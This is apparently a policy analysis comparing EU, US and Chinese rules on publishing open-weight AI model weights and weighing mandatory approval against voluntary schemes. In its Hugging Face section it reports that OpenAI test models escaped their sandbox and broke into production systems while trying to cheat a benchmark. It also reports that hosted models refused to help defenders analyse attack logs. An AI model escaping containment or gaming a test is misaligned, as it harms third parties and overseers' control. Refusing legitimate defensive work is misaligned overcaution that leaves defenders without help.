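The general-purpose rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

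A withdrawal order can end access to a hosted model in Europe, but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine before publication is therefore more useful than a recall afterwards. The threat is more credible against a company with European customers or offices than against a foreign developer that only uploads files.

### The US order and the unpublished framework

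On his first day back in office, President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI order, which had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order directing officials to create a process for the government to test advanced models before release. According to CGTN (2026), the order also covers voluntary work with industry and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software flaws.

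Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it in a secure environment that logs access in detail. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests for this may be classified.

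The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. A source told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined what counts as state-of-the-art abilities or a national security risk. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that open-weight models made by US companies are exempt, and Nolan's sources say the framework appears to leave out open weights in general. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the meeting that they might include open models later.

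All of this comes from people familiar with the meeting, because the administration decided not to publish the framework. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework, in a letter from the AI policy non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until the framework is public, an open-weight developer can't confirm that its models are exempt.

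The exemption could also put developers at a disadvantage. Nolan reports that some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that had been through a government review. If customers did, a review meant for national security would act like a safety label that open models couldn't get.

It is also a missed opportunity to test models before release. A month of government access would be most useful before a release that can't be undone, and would be long enough for an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, which took 22 days. Without the developer's cooperation, CAISI usually has to wait until the weights are public.

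The exemption makes less difference to Chinese developers, whose open models worry US officials most. They wouldn't have to submit anything under a voluntary American framework, even if it covered open weights.

### Does the White House accord cover open weights?

The next agreement covers companies that do publish weights. On 29 September 2026, the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

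- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

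The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly.

Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies have until 31 December to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards. Until then, they could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they would have no shared basis for judging whether those procedures are good enough.

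The accord applies to frontier models, which probably includes open-weight ones, but this is unsettled. Mascellino mentions no exemption for models whose weights the public can download, and several signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, publish weights. But Mascellino also describes no separate rules for publishing weights, and the minimum standards could still include or exclude open-weight models.

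The signatories' open models may also not be advanced enough to count as "frontier" models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on a general index of ability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 53.9. If "frontier" means close to the best hosted models, Nvidia could publish Nemotron without applying the accord to it.

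Even if the accord applies, its controls will be less effective for a downloadable model, because it only monitors the developer's servers. An auditor could check whether Nvidia had tested the weights properly before publication, but the four layers don't include a level of risk at which a company must withhold the weights. Amazon, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and the leading Chinese developers didn't sign the accord.

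Some American states have binding rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report incidents, but they don't need approval to release a model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, including open-weight models.

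### What China's framework asks

China's latest safety framework is more direct about the risks of open models. TC260, a national standards committee, released this third version on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The previous version had already responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

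TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open-source models, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their safety rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit, and impossible for users to adjust. Assessors face a similar trade-off, since open models are easier to audit but can be altered after the assessment.

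The framework asks companies to build safety into every stage of a model's life, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. Industry bodies and the public also have a role in supervision. An official quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes testing that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Another official acknowledges that some areas still lack regular specialist testing, including hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

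The framework calls for stronger security in the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain. It also names things people must not do when they download and use open-source models, according to an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). State media accounts don't list the forbidden acts or describe a test that developers must pass before publishing weights. Rules on downloading and use may help platforms or employers decide what to allow.

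The framework is guidance, even where it sets red lines. In the same interview, carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Companies that follow it may also earn more trust from customers. The regulator that guided the framework also enforces binding rules on AI services, which gives Chinese developers another reason to comply, although the framework is voluntary.

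China's main binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. *Beyond the Binary* notes that they apply to both open and closed models but focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Under Article 17, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. In practice, developers do this before launching a chatbot, so the process works much like approval.

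The measures govern services for the public in mainland China, so publishing weights doesn't appear to trigger this process by itself. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai both publish and host models, so regulators may examine a model as part of a hosted service without deciding whether its weights are safe to release.

Courts also affect what developers owe to people harmed by AI. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports on a recent opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which people harmed by AI that exists only as software must show that the provider was at fault. According to official commentary on the opinion, developers and providers have a greater duty of care when a system is more autonomous. Failing to test an open model could conceivably count as fault, but if somebody else had modified the model, a court would still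 have to decide who was responsible.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

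The draft treats open source more leniently in two ways. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so the controls would not cover DeepSeek's existing downloads. It also offers a simplified licensing process for open-source exports.

New weights aren't public until the developer publishes them, and anyone abroad can download them as soon as it does. If a new model used one of the restricted technologies, the developer might therefore need permission before uploading it, even if only through a simplified export licence. The final rules would have to settle whether the exemption for public technology covers a first release or only copies of technology that was already public.

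Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives officials notice of an export and perhaps a chance to object, but it isn't a licence.

### Does any of the three require approval?

None of the three currently has a general rule requiring developers to get safety approval before publishing weights. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess the risks, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can later order changes or a withdrawal.

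The US review is voluntary, though Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street called it a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reports. Closed-model developers might well feel pressure to take part, but the review reportedly doesn't currently cover open-weight models.

China comes closest to requiring government checks before an open-weight release. Developers must complete a security assessment before offering many public services, and draft export rules could require a licence for some open releases. But an export licence wouldn't necessarily involve the most important safety tests. Officials could base their decision on whether the release would reveal valuable technology, and so approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

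The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Binding | Voluntary | Exempt | Approval before publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Copyright policy and training data summary for all general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for those with systemic risk | The Code of Practice, as one way to show compliance | Qualifying open-source models without systemic risk, from technical documentation and information for companies that build on them; most people who modify a model, from a provider's duties | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall |
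| United States | No federal duty to test before release; disclosure rules in some states, including California | Government review for up to 30 days; the White House accord, with auditors and standards still to come | Open-weight models, reportedly, from the government review; unsettled under the accord | No |
| China | The 2023 measures for public AI services; advance registration for exports of listed technologies | Framework 3.0, which regulators can use as a yardstick | Technology already public, under the draft export rules | No general safety approval, but the draft export rules could require a licence for some new releases |

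## Can voluntary schemes do the work of mandatory approval?

A developer can ignore any voluntary scheme and publish its weights, whereas under mandatory approval an authority could block the release. Supporters of mandatory approval want this power mainly for the most capable models. For open weights, the authority would have to use it before publication, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

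A bad release also mostly harms people who had no say in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model would earn its developer $100 million and be worth $300 million to everyone else, but carries a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion,

which is far more than the total benefit of $400 million. But if the courts would make the developer pay only 1% of the damage, its own expected cost is $10 million, and it gains by publishing.

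The same example shows how approval could go wrong. If the real chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected harm is $100 million, and refusing permission would leave society $300 million worse off. Most of the benefits of open weights go to outsiders too. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a useful model they blocked. The decision depends heavily on the risk of disaster, which current tests can't estimate precisely.

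Competition is the other main argument for approval. A developer that holds back its weights may lose customers to one that doesn't. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. This is especially true of open weights, because a single release gives everyone the same abilities. If nine developers withhold a dangerous model and a tenth publishes a similar one, the nine achieve very little by holding back.

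### What Amodei's proposals would mean for open weights

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table applies them to a company that plans to publish its weights. The details come from Stanton and from Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*.

| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on an open-weight developer |
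|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | It would know more before deciding whether to publish, but would rarely hear about incidents on private machines |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and training | An authority could stop publication while that is still possible |
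| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with roughly an employee's access | Evaluators could check claims about filtered training data, which the weights don't reveal |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors | It would probably have to withhold the weights during the wait, since it couldn't stop others from using them for research |
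| Pacing the frontier | An agency that blocks models above capability thresholds unless safety and security keep up | It would need safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, which current methods can't reliably provide |

Parekh says the testing and pacing principles together come close to "a license to train". For open weights, they could amount to a ban above a certain level of capability, though Amodei says he doesn't want one. In a July statement that Anthropic published, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to find out whether the open ones pose more risk.

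A power to block releases is weaker than mandatory approval, because a developer may go ahead unless the agency acts. An understaffed agency could miss its only chance to stop an open release. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to submit the weights and wait a set time before publishing. They would also need to define a release carefully, because the passage Stanton quotes refers to blocking "commercial model releases", and a free download isn't obviously commercial.

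Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a summary of the results, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. An agency could step in if a developer skipped these steps, used a biased or unqualified evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that an assessment had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

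Much of the June framework would come too late for open weights, because it requires outside evaluation at regular intervals but not before each release. The agency could impose fines, ban the deployment of further models and, in extreme cases, limit the use of models already deployed. Those limits would work for a hosted model but not for private copies. DeepSeek-V3 would also have fallen below the framework's computing threshold, which is the same as the EU's. The November proposal suits open weights better because the government could act before publication.

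When Anthropic released the June framework, Amodei cited aircraft inspections by the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model, according to The Decoder. But aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft if they discover a fault later. Open weights cannot be recalled once they are released, so an inspector would have to find every serious fault before release.

OpenAI's position is less specific. Parekh notes that its leaders called for shared limits on AI capability on the same day as Amodei's essay, but named no government role or means of enforcement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier told reporters he was open to mandatory testing before deployment but that the "right version matters a lot". An article in Tech Policy Press argues for extending the US government's risk review to open-weight models, citing an incident in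 which Kimi K3 escaped its test environment.

Democrats take control of both houses of the US Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto AI regulation.

### The case against approval

Critics say that mandatory approval would protect the leading companies. A large company can afford months of testing and a team of lawyers, while a small one might abandon the release. Closed-model developers would also face less competition from free alternatives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules presented as safety measures end up serving the largest firms. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns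 that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could lead to "digital feudalism".

The best reply is to regulate only the largest developers. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a university or a start-up with modest revenue and spending wouldn't need approval, nor would the volunteer who compressed Heron. This answers much of the objection about cost, but it doesn't help a large developer's open models compete with its rivals' closed ones. It also leaves derivatives unregulated, so the authority would have to judge the original model by what other people could turn it into. That requires worst-case testing, which makes approval more expensive.

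Another objection is that foreign weights would still be easy to download. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and calls for the United States to make safer open models a national priority. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that if the United States restricts American open models, countries that want control over their own AI will build on Chinese ones. The article also opposes requiring federal permission to publish weights and making developers indefinitely liable for what strangers build with them.

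The objection that an American approval rule wouldn't keep Chinese open-weight models from criminals is strong at the moment. Amazon's Ergo trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, so an American authority that had blocked Ergo would not have kept that level of ability from anyone. Amodei's own reasoning supports the objection. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open weights partly because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. An American approval rule likewise wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading an unapproved Chinese model.

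Amodei replies that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would also suffer from an attack. He also wants tighter controls on chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to train models beyond the reach of American law. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) agrees that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain. None of these measures would let an American authority stop a Chinese release. Approval by one country would matter more if its developers took the lead in open weights, or if it blocked a model with a dangerous capability that no foreign model had.

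Critics also argue that the tests are too immature to use in deciding which models may be published. Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". A weak test could block a harmless model, or give a dangerous one official approval that people trust too much.

Supporters of mandatory approval can answer that poor tests are a reason to wait when a mistake would be permanent, since a regulator that delays a safe model can still approve it later. That is a good argument for a short delay on a model with unusual new abilities, but not for an indefinite one, because the public loses the benefits in the meantime and defenders may need the model.

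Informal release restrictions can make model testing worse. In mid-2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects that limits on foreign access also shut out allied countries' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence about what models can do. A formal approval process could avoid this by guaranteeing those institutes access. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, partly to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

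### How Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in

People who defend computer systems have their own reason to oppose restrictions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Fortune (2026), the models entered through the platform's data-processing software and then set up a series of temporary computing environments for the attack.

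Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort real warnings from routine activity, flagged the attack. The hosted models the company first tried were little help with the investigation because the attack commands and exploit code in the log triggered their safeguards. SC Media reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the full log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face fixed the flaw and removed the intruders.

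Running the model in-house also kept sensitive data from the attack, including passwords, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model before an attack, since they may not have time during one.

The case is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders. It also weakens the assumption that closed models are safely contained, because the intruders were a closed-model developer's own agents. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar point about OpenAI's failure to keep its model inside the test environment.

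Still, this is one company's account of one incident, and that company's business includes hosting open models. A hosted service for vetted defenders might have solved the refusal problem, although Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to an outside company. The defenders also didn't need the most powerful model available to read a log. An approval rule that allowed GLM-5.2 and blocked only much more capable models would not have affected this investigation.

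However, a rule that required stronger refusals might have denied Hugging Face the help it got from a model that would work with attack code. An assessor might count that behavior against the model in a safety test. This is another reason to base approval on what worst-case testing shows a model can enable, rather than on how often it refuses.

### Who signed the letter for open weights?

The defenders' argument is central to an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed first. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not sign, nor did any of the leading Chinese developers.

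The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a wide community can find and fix flaws. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". The letter doesn't commit anyone to test a model before publishing it, but a company could sign it and still support mandatory testing of the most capable models.

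OpenAI may be doing that. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, and Altman said he was open to mandatory testing.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials while vaccines and other defences take years. The Hugging Face case offers little evidence about that danger, since a company can repair its servers in days.

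Money probably influences both sides. Axios observes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models that only they control. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. All this is a reason to prefer tests that neither side controls, though it doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

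### How well have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents for evidence, using information available by the end of 2024.

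The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

Companies did much worse on protecting weights, with an average of 17%. The three indicators covered cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting which staff could reach the weights. The 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points between them, and the other 11 got zero. Several of those 11, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, publish weights. Open-weight developers need this protection too, because once a model leaks, they can no longer test it before release or decide not to release it.

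A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, which companies had promised to provide only under the commitment on public reporting. The scores therefore measure how much the public could verify, which was about half. Some companies may have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues also criticise the commitments as vague and as unsuitable for some signatories, which mostly don't develop models.

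More recent evidence on open-weight models is worse. In RAND's review, only one of 37 model families followed all four proposed approaches to evaluation. The developers had not promised to follow them, but the result suggests that good practice is not spreading quickly on its own.

Amodei is more hopeful that responsible practices could spread voluntarily. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the effect plausible but considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. Among open-weight developers, Z.ai's safety delay in August and DeepSeek's written policy in December might be signs of the same effect, though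 nobody has shown that one led to the other.

Anthropic has also adopted some of the November principles itself. It waits 14 days before letting each new model help with research on improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. The company says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check such claims. The 2023 commitments included no equivalent check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as compliance and require companies to report on it, for example after six months.

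### Trading legal protection for open releases

Some proposals keep participation voluntary but offer developers a reward they can lose. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a scheme of this kind based on antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. The leading AI companies want legal protection (a safe harbour) to cooperate on security threats without fear of being sued.

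Under the proposal, a company that claims the safe harbour could work with its rivals on safety and on preventing theft of their models. In return, it would commit to publishing the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, provided each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute think tank hopes that regular releases would give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, since companies now struggle to plan around occasional American releases.

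This would bring outside evaluation to companies that might otherwise publish nothing. But the reward is mainly for publishing, and everyone involved would want the model to pass on time. The evaluator would need a fixed standard and the freedom to delay a release without the company losing its protection. However, if the company kept its protection no matter how often its models failed, it could submit only models it expected to fail.

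The antitrust protection is also in dispute. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The dispute matters for release protocols too, because an agreement among rivals to hold back certain models could look like an agreement to limit supply.

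### Private verifiers, purchasing and insurance

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers of certified AI models and applications some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to set the standards and certify the products. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

Private verifiers can hire specialists and update their tests faster than most agencies. But a developer can choose the least demanding verifier, the same weakness that ruined TRUSTe's seal. To address this, Anthropic's June framework suggests that the government could license and rate evaluators, assign highly rated ones to developers at random, and pay them from a common fund. Amodei's November proposal would also allow licensed outsiders to do the testing, but as part of a mandatory system.

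Anthropic and Amodei reject the legal protection that SB 813 offered to certified developers. They argue that a company that follows safety rules should still be liable if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Otherwise, a developer that had passed the required test would have less reason to look for dangers the test missed. But without some legal protection, a voluntary certificate may not be worth the cost of worst-case testing. As a compromise, courts could treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof.

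For open weights, the protection would also have to cover only the certified files. If someone fine-tuned Heron into a tool for fraud, a court would still have to decide whether Heron's developer should have expected it.

Governments and large companies could use their purchasing power instead. A health ministry could require every supplier to use the exact version of a model that an independent laboratory had tested, identified by its hash. Heron's developer might give the model away and have no contract to lose, but the homework firm and the cloud company that hosts Heron could lose contracts, so they would have a reason to avoid untested versions wherever the developer was based. However, this would mostly protect the ministry's own users, because its rules would not affect a private user who wanted the model for an attack.

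Insurers could set similar conditions. Before covering the homework firm, an insurer could ask for test results and raise the premium if the firm used an unknown derivative. This would work best for common, measurable losses such as privacy breaches. Insurers have little data on catastrophic misuse and would probably cap payouts for it. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, so the developer might never face a claim.

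The table compares what each arrangement could take away from a company that cheats, and whom it would reach.

| Arrangement | What a cheat could lose | Foreign developers | Makers of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Reputation | Only if they make the promise | Rarely |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Protection for cooperation with rivals | Only those that want to join in | No |
| Private certificate with legal protection | The certificate and its protection; a lax verifier could lose its own status | Mainly those that people can sue locally | Only if they get their own version certified |
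| Purchasing condition | Contracts | Yes, through hosts and suppliers | Yes, if they or their customers sell to the buyer |
| Insurance condition | Cover, or money if the insurer refuses a claim | Only if they or their hosts want cover | Businesses, but seldom hobbyists |
| Mandatory approval | Fines, or permission to release | Only where the authority has some hold over the company or its hosts | Few, if the law exempts small developers |

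Voluntary arrangements influence only developers that want the rewards they offer. A Chinese company that publishes its weights for free, has little American business and doesn't care about an American certificate could decline every arrangement. Only an approval law in its own country could reliably stop it from publishing.
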